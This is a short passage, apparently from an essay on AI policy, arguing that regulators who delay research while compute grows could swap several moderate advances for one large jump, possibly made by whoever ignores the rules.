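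Even if a regulator succeeded in delaying an idea, the idea could be worth more when it appeared. If compute had grown a millionfold in the meantime, as *AI 2040* proposes, a gain that grew with compute as steeply as the Transformer's would be nearly 50 times as large. Restraining research while compute grows could therefore replace several moderate improvements with one very large one, which might come from whoever was least willing to follow the rules.
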